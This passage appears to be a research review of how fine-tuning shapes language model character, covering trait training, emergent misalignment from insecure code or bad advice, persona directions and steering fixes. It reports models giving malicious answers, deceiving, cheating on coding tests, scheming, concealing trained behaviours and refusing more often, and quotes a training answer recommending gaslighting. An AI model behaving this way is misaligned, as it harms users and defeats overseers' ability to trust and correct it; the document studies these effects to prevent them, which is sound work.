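In one example, a user suggested that vaccines are mostly a way for doctors to make money. The Llama model steered toward sarcasm replied in capitals and joined long strings of words with hyphens, while the trained version mocked the claim in normal sentences. The steering coefficient seems to have been too high, and the researchers hadn't matched the methods on persona strength here either.

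The judge was GLM-4.5-Air, which had also served as the teacher. It may rate text that resembles its own more highly, and the trained models had learned from its answers, whereas the steered models had not. This can't explain the wins over models trained only by distillation, because both versions had the same teacher. The results for system prompts are odd if the judge was measuring coherence in the usual sense. On Llama, the trained model beat prompted responses more often than it beat steered ones, yet Bas and Novak found prompted text from the same model far more coherent than steered text. Maiya and colleagues mention that Llama and Qwen overact when prompted and that Gemma does so less. The judge probably counted exaggeration as incoherence, so the win rates reflect naturalness as much as coherence.

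They tested general ability by running five standard benchmarks on three of the personas. The table shows two of these: TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and the MMLU exam.

| Test and model | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Llama | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| TruthfulQA, Gemma | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |
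| MMLU, Llama | 67.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
| MMLU, Qwen | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
| MMLU, Gemma | 60.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 56.8 |

The misaligned persona caused the largest losses. Its constitution calls for plausible but misleading answers, so the model may be expressing the trait rather than losing knowledge. Qwen's results fit this explanation well, because its truthfulness score fell by 19 points while its exam score hardly changed.

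In Maiya and colleagues' tests on Qwen, both benevolent personas lowered the TruthfulQA score by about 7 points, with a standard error of little more than 1, and raised the score on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, from 59.5% to about 70%. The effect on Qwen was therefore mixed, and Maiya and colleagues are too generous when they conclude that only the misaligned persona caused notable changes. *Character training side effects* likewise reports that most character-trained models take on their intended values but change in other ways too. Maiya and colleagues didn't run the benchmarks on steered or prompted models, so their results don't show whether character training reduces ability less than steering does.

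### Rewarding beneficial traits

Maiya and colleagues trained on example answers, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) defines 15 beneficial traits, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (openness to correction and shutdown). A language model then wrote realistic conversations, each based on one trait and one of 12 domains, such as health, law or engineering. Conversations based on planning for downsides, for example, included one about stopping a medication safely and another about a risky firmware update. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer, and the training rewarded answers that met them.

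Two models then went through the same amount of reinforcement learning from the same starting point. The baseline trained only on OpenAI's standard data, while the other model trained on a mix in which beneficial-trait conversations replaced 5% of that data. On new conversations about seven of the traits, the baseline scored 0.406 and the trait-trained model scored 0.607.

To test how far the change spread, the researchers ran 53 evaluations that other teams inside and outside OpenAI had built, covering deception, cheating on tests, health advice and other topics. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and the average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

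The training data covered 12 domains, so some of those evaluations inevitably resembled it. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore trained another model in which the special 5% consisted entirely of health conversations, and tested it on other subjects. It scored higher than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, by 11.3 points on average. On coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for honest behaviour rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. Its gain on a general test of misalignment, from 0.840 to 0.877, could be due to chance. In the reverse experiment, which left out health and science, the model still improved on health and mental-health evaluations.

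*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found similar spread in a much smaller model and without reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned a Mistral 7B model, previously trained only to be helpful, on 1,000 examples. Half were ordinary requests, and half were safe answers to one kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. All the resulting models became safer across a broad benchmark of harmful requests, including in categories the researchers had filtered out of the training data.

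A general habit of refusing could produce that result without any change in character. But the models also took on the views behind their training answers. Del Pinal and colleagues had written the safe answers to fit one of four constitutions, three of them based on ethical theories. A model trained on consequentialist answers about one kind of harm later agreed more with consequentialist statements than with rule-based ones. The constitution that gave the safest model after broad training wasn't always the one that spread best from narrow training, so a developer can't predict the second result from the first.

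These results are the beneficial counterpart of emergent misalignment. Jagadeesh and colleagues suspect that many evaluations depend on a few shared tendencies, so that reinforcing a tendency in one domain improves behaviour in others. Across the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations, a single factor accounted for 28% of the variation, against 15% to 21% when they shuffled the scores at random. But the average correlation between two evaluations was only 0.107. There seems to be a common tendency, though most differences between models are specific to particular tests.

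### Other explanations for the gains

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether practice on the trait conversations, which were unusual and difficult, would have helped under any reward. They trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and for following instructions. That model did not improve significantly over the baseline on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. This is a strong control because only the reward differed.

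Refusals also explain part of the result. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday chat requests, compared with 1.5%. In an evaluation of users' emotional reliance on the model, refusals rose from 7% to 40%. To remove this effect, the researchers compared the models only on prompts that both had answered. The trait-trained model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

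But seven of those 20 evaluations test traits that the model had been rewarded for, and these show the largest gains, about 0.20 on average. The average gain on the other 13 is about 0.06, and on several tests of serious misbehaviour the difference nearly disappears. The trained model scored 0.551 for avoiding scheming, against the baseline's 0.549, and 0.610 for avoiding deception in its reasoning, against the baseline's 0.613. These figures suggest that on prompts that invite misconduct, the training mostly taught the model to decline more often. Declining can be the right response to such prompts, so the figures don't mean the gains are illusory.

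A model might also behave better only because it recognises that it is being tested. This is less likely in the 16 of the 53 evaluations that use data from real conversations with OpenAI's products. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of those 16, by 3.6 points on average, compared with 9.1 points for the whole set. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to what users would notice.

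The training doesn't appear to have reduced the model's abilities. The trait-trained model scored 76.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5% for the baseline, and 30.5% on a software engineering test, compared with the baseline's 23.4%.

### Holding up under harmful prompts and harmful fine-tuning

To test persistence, Jagadeesh and colleagues put a persona prompt before each conversation. One harmful persona gave misleading and overconfident medical advice, and another gave mental-health responses that OpenAI's rules forbid. A third was a careful and helpful medical adviser. The table shows average scores over five health and mental-health evaluations.

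| Prompt | Baseline | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Harmful medical persona | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Harmful mental-health persona | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Helpful medical persona | 0.483 | 0.548 |

With the harmful medical persona, the baseline lost 64% of its score and the trait-trained model lost 26%. Both models improved by about the same amount with the helpful persona, so the trait-trained model hadn't simply become less responsive to prompts. This selective resistance is better than a persona that no instruction can change, because developers usually want a model to accept legitimate roles and reject harmful ones.

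The baseline here had gone through the same amount of reinforcement learning, so the extra resistance must come from the trait conversations and their rewards. However, the test used only two harmful prompts, and all five evaluations concerned health, one of the training domains. It doesn't show whether the model would resist, for example, a prompt to deceive users about their finances.

In the other test, the researchers fine-tuned the models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice and measured how far their scores fell, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

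| Evaluation | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, so beneficial-trait training did little to prevent the bad behaviour itself. The damage spread well beyond medicine in the model without reinforcement learning but much less in the trait-trained model, which may have been less likely to generalize from the bad behaviour.

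The comparison can't show that the traits were responsible. The model in the first column had had no reinforcement learning, so the two models differed in a large amount of standard training as well as in the trait data. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that extensive reinforcement learning of any kind might entrench a model's existing behaviour. Running the same harmful fine-tuning on the baseline from the prompt test would have separated the two explanations. Jagadeesh and colleagues also warn that if training can entrench a good persona, it might entrench a bad one.

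Neither this study nor *Open Character Training* compares a trained trait with a steered one under further training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) did test whether character training holds up when a model, gpt-oss-20b, is later rewarded for breaking the rules of that training. The model still learned to break them, though some of its trained traits survived.

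## How narrow fine-tuning spreads into broad misalignment

The effects of harmful training can spread beyond its subject, just as those of beneficial training can. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example, a user made an ordinary programming request and received code with a security flaw and no warning about it. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of them: the model suggested violence as a way to make money, told users to electrocute themselves and called for the end of humanity.

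How often a fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that in the original work, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of answers to 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance. The 6% is probably the better estimate of how common the problem was, because the researchers couldn't have picked those questions for their striking answers. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, and most later studies use the same thresholds.

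In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the vulnerable code nearly identical but changed the requests so that the user wanted it as material for a security course. After fine-tuning on this version, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the flaws in the code can't explain the effect alone.

### Two explanations

Nadaf contrasts two explanations. On the inference account, the training data are evidence about their author. Someone who quietly puts security holes in other people's code is probably malicious in other ways too. A language model has learned from many kinds of author, so fine-tuning on such code can shift its internal representation of who is writing, and that representation affects its answers on every subject. If the training prompts ask for the insecure code as teaching material, the flaws have an innocent explanation and the shift doesn't happen.

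On the accumulation account, the broad misbehaviour is a by-product of training, which changes whichever weights reduce the model's errors on the examples. Some of those weights also affect unrelated behaviour, so that behaviour changes too, without the model inferring anything about who wrote the examples.

OpenAI's explanation is close to the inference account. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes models as learning "personas", or types of people, from their training text, and attributes broad misalignment to an internal feature for a misaligned persona. The accompanying paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reports the effect in models without safety training as well, so fine-tuning can't be causing it only by removing safety training.

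Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, reached a similar conclusion by measuring activations in Qwen2.5-32B. They tracked how far fine-tuning moved the chat model back towards its base version and along a persona direction (the average difference between activations on misaligned and aligned answers). Fine-tuning on secure code moved the model back towards the base version about as far as fine-tuning on insecure code did. Only insecure code moved it towards the misaligned persona, and only when they trained LoRA adapters instead of all the weights.

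Nadaf tested three predictions of the inference account. First, the link between the bad examples and bad behaviour elsewhere should exist before fine-tuning starts. Second, bad examples from several fields should cause more widespread misbehaviour than the same number from one field, because they give more evidence about the author. Third, the misbehaviour shouldn't spread if the model can't represent the author during fine-tuning.

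### Finding the persona before fine-tuning

Nadaf looked for the author representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model wrote an answer under a neutral system prompt, then read it twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical both times, any difference in activations over its tokens came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf computed the four main directions of these differences for each of four fields: code, medicine, finance and sports. Each field's four directions form a subspace, which works like a steering vector with several components.

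The subspaces for different fields overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 means identical and random subspaces would score about 0.0008. About 82% of their shared part lay outside a matching subspace for writing style. The model therefore seems to represent reckless speakers in a similar way whatever the topic.

Nadaf tested whether fine-tuning uses this link from the start by measuring how the first training step changed the probability of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one. In 69% of question groups, a first step on insecure code raised this relative probability more than a first step on the educational version did. But the difference was only about 7% of the rise that both versions produced, and a first step on harmless chat had at least as strong an effect as one on insecure code. After full training, the models trained on educational code gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0%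 of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for those trained on insecure code. This is the opposite of what Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o, so this model's behaviour did not reproduce the control result that best supports the inference account.

The evidence on spreading bad data over several fields is also mixed. Nadaf held the amount of training text fixed and compared a model trained on four fields with four single-field adapters whose weights were added together. Training on four fields made misaligned answers more probable than merging the adapters did. But it raised the probability of aligned answers by a larger margin, so the four-field model looks less misaligned when both kinds of answer are counted. In generated text, the four-field model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for the single-field models, but this gap could be due to chance.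 These results don't support a conclusion as firm as Nadaf's that diluting bad data across topics makes misalignment worse.

### Removing and adding the persona in the activations

The interventions gave much clearer results. For most of them, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice. At layers 18, 24 and 30, every training run in the main experiment replaced the activation h with

h′ = h − QQᵀh,

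where the columns of Q are the perpendicular unit vectors that span the persona subspace at that layer. This is the projection that removes a single direction, extended to as many as four. Nadaf turned it off before testing, so the results show what the weights had learned without the subspace.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Control |
|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% | |
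| Subspace removed during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Subspace removed at run time, after fine-tuning | 17.7%, down from 27.9% | 28.2% with a random subspace removed |
| Persona direction added to the original model | 45.4% | 0.0% with a random vector of the same length |
| Weight updates kept out of the subspace | 26.6% | 26.7% with unrestricted updates |

With the subspace removed during fine-tuning, none of the 2,100 answers across three training runs and 83 groups of questions were misaligned. The answers also became slightly more coherent. The same intervention cut the rate of misaligned answers from 25.9% to 0.0% for extreme sports advice, and it still worked when the financial training ran twice as long.

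Deleting any directions destroys some information, so Nadaf included a control that deleted random directions, matched to the persona subspace in number, layers and operation. But in a stream with 5,120 dimensions, four random directions hold on average only 4/5,120 (0.08%) of an activation's squared length, and the persona subspace holds much more. Part of the effect might therefore come from removing directions that the model uses heavily, whatever they represent. Nadaf didn't test this by deleting other directions that hold as much of the squared length as the persona subspace.

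One alternative explanation is that the projection damages the model's normal assistant behaviour, since the subspace overlaps considerably with a known direction for the assistant character. Nadaf made the subspace perpendicular to that direction and repeated the training. The rate was still 0.0%, so damage along the assistant direction doesn't explain the result.

Nadaf also ran the opposite test, adding the leading persona direction to the original model at the same three layers, with no fine-tuning. The dose is the length of the added vector as a fraction of a typical activation's length. A dose of 0.1 had no effect, 0.2 produced 5.6% misaligned answers, 0.25 produced 19.8% and 0.3 produced 45.4%. At 0.3, 98% of answers were still coherent, but at 0.5 fewer than 5% were.

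The result shows that the direction can cause broad misalignment, but it is weaker evidence about how fine-tuning does so. The direction came from contrasting a reckless speaker with a careful one, so we would expect a large amount of it to make a model reckless. Drake and Eberstadt ran a test closer to the original phenomenon. They took a direction from the misaligned answers of one fine-tuned 32B model and added it to another model that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when random directions were added.

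Removing the subspace at run time from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misalignment (95% interval 17% to 52%). Nadaf suggests that the misbehaviour may use other routes once training has established it, or that the run-time operation may be too weak. Drake and Eberstadt's results suggest that weakness is at least part of the explanation. In a 32B model trained on bad medical advice, removing the persona direction from one band of layers cut the misalignment rate from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing it from every layer cut the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent.

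### The lesson disappeared as well

Nadaf required in advance that the model keep the narrow behaviour from its training, to within 5 percentage points. The ordinary fine-tuned model gave reckless financial advice on 90.2% of the relevant questions, while the model trained with the subspace projected out never did. The projection had therefore stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour as well as from becoming broadly misaligned.

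This is partly due to how the narrow behaviour was measured. Nadaf counted it as present when an answer about finance scored below 50 for alignment. Anything that raises alignment scores everywhere must also reduce the share of finance answers below 50, so the two results aren't independent. It is also hard to see how the model could keep giving reckless financial advice without any of the recklessness that spread to other subjects.

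A developer who had accidentally trained a model on bad advice would be glad to be rid of it, but the projection might also have removed the model's ability to portray any character, including a villain in a story. Nadaf tested neither that ability nor general ability on this model. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente propose that emergent misalignment itself involves a decline in the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. If so, an ordinary misaligned model may also have lost some of this ability, which makes such tests look more important.

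Drake and Eberstadt projected a persona direction out of Qwen2.5-32B while training a LoRA adapter on insecure code, then stopped projecting before the test. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they projected out a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code in 8.0% of cases, compared with 10.4% for the random control. They measured this skill by the flaws in the code, which avoids the circularity in Nadaf's test. The result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that the projection can separate a skill from a persona when the skill isn't itself a way of treating the user badly.

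### Why the same projection failed in the weights

Nadaf also tried to keep fine-tuning out of the persona subspace by filtering the weight updates. For this test the adapters covered only the matrices that write to the residual stream. Before each update, a filter removed the part of the gradient that would make these matrices write along the persona directions:

∇B ← (I − UUᵀ)∇B.

Here B is the output half of the adapter, and the columns of U span the persona directions from all three layers. With the filter, the model learned the financial task about as well as it did without it, and became just as misaligned.

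This is consistent with the exact match between projecting activations and editing weights, because that match requires removing the direction from the whole matrix, as in W − ddᵀW. Nadaf's filter restricts only the change to W, so the original W can still write along the persona direction. Suppose W adds one unit of the persona for each unit of some input. If fine-tuning in an earlier layer raises that input from 1 to 3, the persona component also rises from 1 to 3, even though no update points along the persona direction. This mechanism fits Nadaf's interpretation that fine-tuning writes the disposition "obliquely". With the opposite filter, which allowed updates only along the persona directions, the model was less misaligned (11.5%) and learned the financial lesson less strongly.

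Nadaf then tried three edits to the weights of finished models and judged them by the probabilities the models assigned to prepared answers, not by newly generated text. The first was meant to delete the general disposition while keeping the ability to portray a bad author on request. It weakened that ability slightly more than the disposition, though the difference was within the noise. The second used a selective form of weight arithmetic to subtract the persona component from the fine-tuned model's weight change. This component made up only 0.3% of the change, and subtracting it didn't reduce broad misalignment.

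The third edit projected the persona out of the matrices that write to the residual stream. Nadaf then added the persona direction at run time to test whether the misbehaviour was harder to bring back. It returned with the same amount of the direction as in the unedited model. This is a harsh test, because the added vector bypasses the edited matrices and the later layers can still respond to it. Stronger evidence against the edit came when Nadaf extracted the persona again and found about 97% of it inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to have cleared. The direction can't reappear if an edit covers everything that writes to the stream, so presumably some part of the model that the edit missed was still writing it.

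All three edits used the same simple method to translate the persona subspace from activations into weights. Nadaf found that the translated subspace overlaps with the weight directions of misalignment about as much as chance would predict. The fine-tuned models' weight changes were concentrated in another subspace, which Nadaf calls the write core. Nadaf never edited the write core after training. Barring fine-tuning from it reduced the relative probability of misaligned answers more than barring fine-tuning from a random subspace did, but also removed much of the models' ability to portray a bad author.

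The failures are therefore evidence against one way of choosing weight edits, in one 14B model with LoRA adapters. They don't show that weight edits can't repair a misaligned model, since subtracting the whole task vector would restore the original model exactly. But that would also remove everything else the model learned from the fine-tuning. It is hard to find the part of the task vector that causes the misalignment, and using a direction that works well in the activations seems to be a poor way to find it.

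### Steering away from the persona made the model worse

Pushing a model away from a persona during training can make it more misaligned, even if removing the persona prevents misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a 7B Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice and subtracted a persona vector from its activations throughout training. Subtracting the vector raised the average misalignment rate over three training runs from 24.2% to 49.7%. Subtracting a random vector of the same length gave a rate between 15.5% and 19.4%.

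The likely reason is that the weights learn to compensate for the subtraction. Suppose fitting the training examples requires a persona component of 2. If the software subtracts 4 on every run, the weights have to produce 6, and they still produce 6 after the subtraction stops. (Preventative steering uses the same mechanism in the other direction.) A projection sets the component to zero whatever the weights produce, so producing more would not improve the fit.

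Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing the persona direction can backfire when the training data are openly harmful, like bad medical advice, but works when the harm is hidden, as in insecure code. However, they subtracted a vector in the first case and projected out a direction in the second, so the difference may come from the operation. Nadaf used projection on openly harmful advice about finance and sports, and it did not backfire. The two studies also differ in model size and in how much of the model they trained. Projecting the persona out of the 7B model during the same medical training would show whether the operation explains the difference.

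Steering towards the persona while training on insecure code produced no more misalignment than steering with a random vector. The researchers take this as evidence that broad misalignment involves more than movement along one direction. Compensation explains the result equally well, because if steering already supplies the persona, training changes the weights less to produce it.

### Which training runs spread

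Broad misalignment depends on how a model is trained as well as on the data. On Qwen2.5-32B, Drake and Eberstadt got 3.4% misaligned answers after training a LoRA adapter on insecure code, but only 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same examples. In a separate series, smaller adapters gave more misaligned answers, 10.4% at rank 1 compared with 1.3% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter lacks the room that full fine-tuning has to learn the coding flaw separately, so it uses the existing persona as a shortcut.

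Full fine-tuning can still cause misalignment. Training on bad medical advice this way produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time, and training on insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned. The effect of adapter size also depends on the model, since the 7B and 14B versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time at every adapter rank.

The most openly harmful data may not cause the broadest misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt had the harmfulness of four datasets rated from 0 to 100 and fully fine-tuned the 32B models on each. The last column shows how much a small movement along the persona direction changed the fine-tuned model's training error.

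| Training data | Rated harmfulness | Misaligned answers | Effect on training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% | 0.004 |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% | 0.150 |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% | 0.130 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% | 0.106 |

The effect on training error predicts the order of the four datasets perfectly, while rated harmfulness predicts it badly. However, a correct order of four has a 1 in 24 chance of arising by luck, and each figure comes from one training run. Still, the result suggests a way to combine the two explanations. The persona exists before training, as the inference account requires, and optimization determines how much fine-tuning uses it, according to how much it helps to fit the examples.

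Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, provide more evidence for the role of optimization. They trained LoRA adapters on several kinds of bad advice and found that misalignment usually rose as training error fell. They then varied the learning schedule on risky financial advice, looking for a run that learned the training data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. On the larger question sets, no run with equal or lower training error scored more than about 5 points out of 100 higher for alignment. Soligo and colleagues earlier found that the broad solution is easier to reach and more stable than a narrow one. Drake and Eberstadt's result for insecure code shows that a narrow solution can exist, but changing the schedule alone doesn't seem to produce it.

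Another of Zhang and colleagues' findings fits the inference account less well. They fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted human answers to chemistry questions on a public forum. Both sets caused broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers caused more. Highly upvoted answers are poor evidence of a malicious author, so some of the damage must come from something else, such as the loss of earlier safety training.

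Their work also helps explain why a misaligned model goes wrong on some questions and not others. A question's activations before fine-tuning accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. Fine-tuning also changed the activations on training questions and unrelated test questions in similar directions, and the changes were most alike for questions whose activations were already similar. This would be expected if fine-tuning shifts the activations for every input in much the same way.

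Fine-tuning on answers that express a character may affect a model's behavior more broadly than fine-tuning on incorrect answers. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on answers to questions about health, careers and car maintenance, written in the voice of an evil character. These models gave much more malicious answers to other prompts than models trained on incorrect advice, whose malice scores were near zero. Training on the evil character's answers barely changed MMLU exam scores, while training on incorrect advice lowered them.

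This supports the inference account, because open malice reveals more about an author than a wrong answer does. But the evil answers also train malice directly, so seeing it elsewhere is less surprising than it was with insecure code. The score for incorrect advice was probably near zero partly because Su and colleagues counted only clear intent to harm or control people, or the promotion of illegal or plainly unethical acts.

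### The same misalignment rate can hide different behaviour

Two models with the same misalignment rate may misbehave in different ways. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours separately, using 3,202 test items and 13 fine-tuning datasets on each of eight open models. They left out items from the field of the training data, so that bad medical advice from a model trained to give it wouldn't count as spread. For each behaviour, they compared its rate before fine-tuning, r, with its rate afterwards, r′:

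shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

If a model deceives in 50% of its answers before fine-tuning and 75% afterwards, the shift is 0.5, because the rate has covered half the remaining distance to 100%. These are average shifts over the 13 datasets for five of the models:

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Help with weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.176 |
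| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.080 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Susceptibility had no clear relationship with model size. Deception rose in every model, but the formula makes these rises look large. The rate was already between 46% and 70% before fine-tuning, so a modest increase was a large share of the possible rise. Training on good answers to the same questions caused almost no shift, which suggests that the bad answers were responsible.

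Some of the differences between models may have other causes. Ministral lost 6.7 points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. Because of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design, the LoRA adapters reached the attention parts of only 16 of its 64 layers, and Domingues and colleagues suggest that this limited the effect. They also trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

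The rate of misaligned answers to the usual eight questions measures overall misalignment fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84 with the average shift in behaviour. But it can miss specific changes. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a rate of zero on those questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. A repair that brings the rate to zero could therefore leave the model more deceptive than it was before the harmful training.

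### Repairing a misaligned model by steering

Herbster and colleagues took an honesty vector from the original Llama-3.3-70B and applied it to a copy that risky financial training had made less honest. The vector worked almost as well on the copy. The original model scored 81.2% under the target method and 75.5% under the reflection method, and the steered copy scored within 2 points of the original under both.

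Steering with the vector overrides one trait more than it reverses the damage. Herbster and colleagues tested only honesty on that copy, so the steered model might still give risky advice while being honest. The vector may be more useful for finding problems than for fixing them. In models that other researchers had trained to conceal a particular behaviour, an automated investigator using the vector uncovered that behaviour about 80% to 90% of the time, compared with about 40% with an earlier honesty-steering tool.

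A fuller repair may have to restore what the harmful training weakened as well as suppress what it strengthened. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 internal features that the training weakened most. Steering misaligned models towards any one of several of these features, at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation, made them behave well again. This may also help explain why Nadaf's run-time removal only partly worked, since removing a bad persona doesn't restore the good features that training weakened.

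Developers can also repair the weights. Drake and Eberstadt note that *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports realigning a misaligned model with a small amount of corrective fine-tuning. However, a model that passes ordinary tests after such a repair may still misbehave when a prompt resembles the harmful training data.

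## Steering during training to control what the weights learn

When Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a persona vector during harmful training, the model became more misaligned, probably because its weights learned to compensate for the subtraction. Preventative steering uses this compensation by adding the vector for an unwanted trait while the model trains on data that show the trait, so that training needs to change the weights less to produce it.

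### Adding a trait to keep it out of the weights

During fine-tuning, the software adds the trait's steering vector v to the residual stream at one layer, at every token:

h′ = h + εv.

The coefficient ε sets the strength of the steering vector. The vector stays fixed, so training can change only the weights. The software stops adding the vector once training ends.

In their main experiment, Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 malicious answers and added an "evil" vector at layer 20 of 28. In one training example, a user asks how to help someone become more open to other perspectives, and the answer recommends gaslighting that person and cutting them off from outside views.

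A simple model shows why adding malice can leave less of it in the weights. Let a be the amount of the trait that the weights produce, and suppose that matching the training answers requires an amount of 2. If the training error is ½(a + ε − 2)², training pushes a in proportion to

2 − a − ε.

The table shows what happens to a model that starts at a = 0.

| Strength ε | First push on a | Value of a after training |
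|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | 2 |
| 1 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 |

A positive push teaches the trait and a negative one suppresses it. At ε = 3, the vector adds more of the trait than the data require, so training suppresses the trait until the model has less of it than at the start. A model that already has the trait (a = 2) also ends at −1, because the final value is always 2 − ε. Preventative steering should therefore be able to remove an existing trait as well as prevent a new one.

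Grant and colleagues computed the direction in which training would move the activations and took its cosine similarity with the "evil" vector. Without steering it was +0.0122, so the data pushed the model towards malice. Steering at ε = 2 reversed the push, giving −0.0214. The values are small because an activation has thousands of other directions to move in. Steering with a random vector of the same length also created a push against that vector, but there was no existing push from the data to reverse.

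The same mechanism can help a model learn something useful. In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on worked answers to maths problems. During training, they steered each model's activations away from those typical of its own answers and towards those typical of the worked answers. They then tested the models without steering. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 62.8% of grade-school problems, averaged over three runs, compared with 58.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. When steered with random vectors during training, it did worse than after ordinary fine-tuning.

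They suggest that the vector supplied the style and format of the worked answers, so the weights learned how to get the answers right. In support of this, training with the vector changed the activations in a direction almost at right angles to it (a cosine of −0.05), whereas ordinary training moved them towards it. Adding the vector back at run time also lowered accuracy. The method didn't reliably help with coding, and on a Llama model it worked only at other layers.

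### Asking for the trait in words

Inoculation prompting replaces the vector with a temporary request for the trait in the training prompts. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in the same month, in two papers titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

In their simplest test, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often wrote in capitals. When the instruction was to write in capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

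They also tried the method on emergent misalignment. A single sentence telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced broad misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and answers expressing odd tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset.

The prompt has to describe the trait. For insecure code, a prompt worked if it mentioned that the model's code often has a subtle error, but a very similar prompt without that detail did not. The benefit therefore doesn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

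Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. One of their experiments supports this well. They taught a Qwen model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" speaks Spanish, and found that prompts relying on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them. The explanation also accounts for Betley and colleagues' control experiment, in which the request for insecure code as teaching material acted as an inoculation.

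Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation prompting on cheating in coding tests, sycophancy, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. They trained a Qwen base model entirely on code written to pass only the test case in the prompt. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training, presumably because it had learned the format and syntax without learning to cheat.

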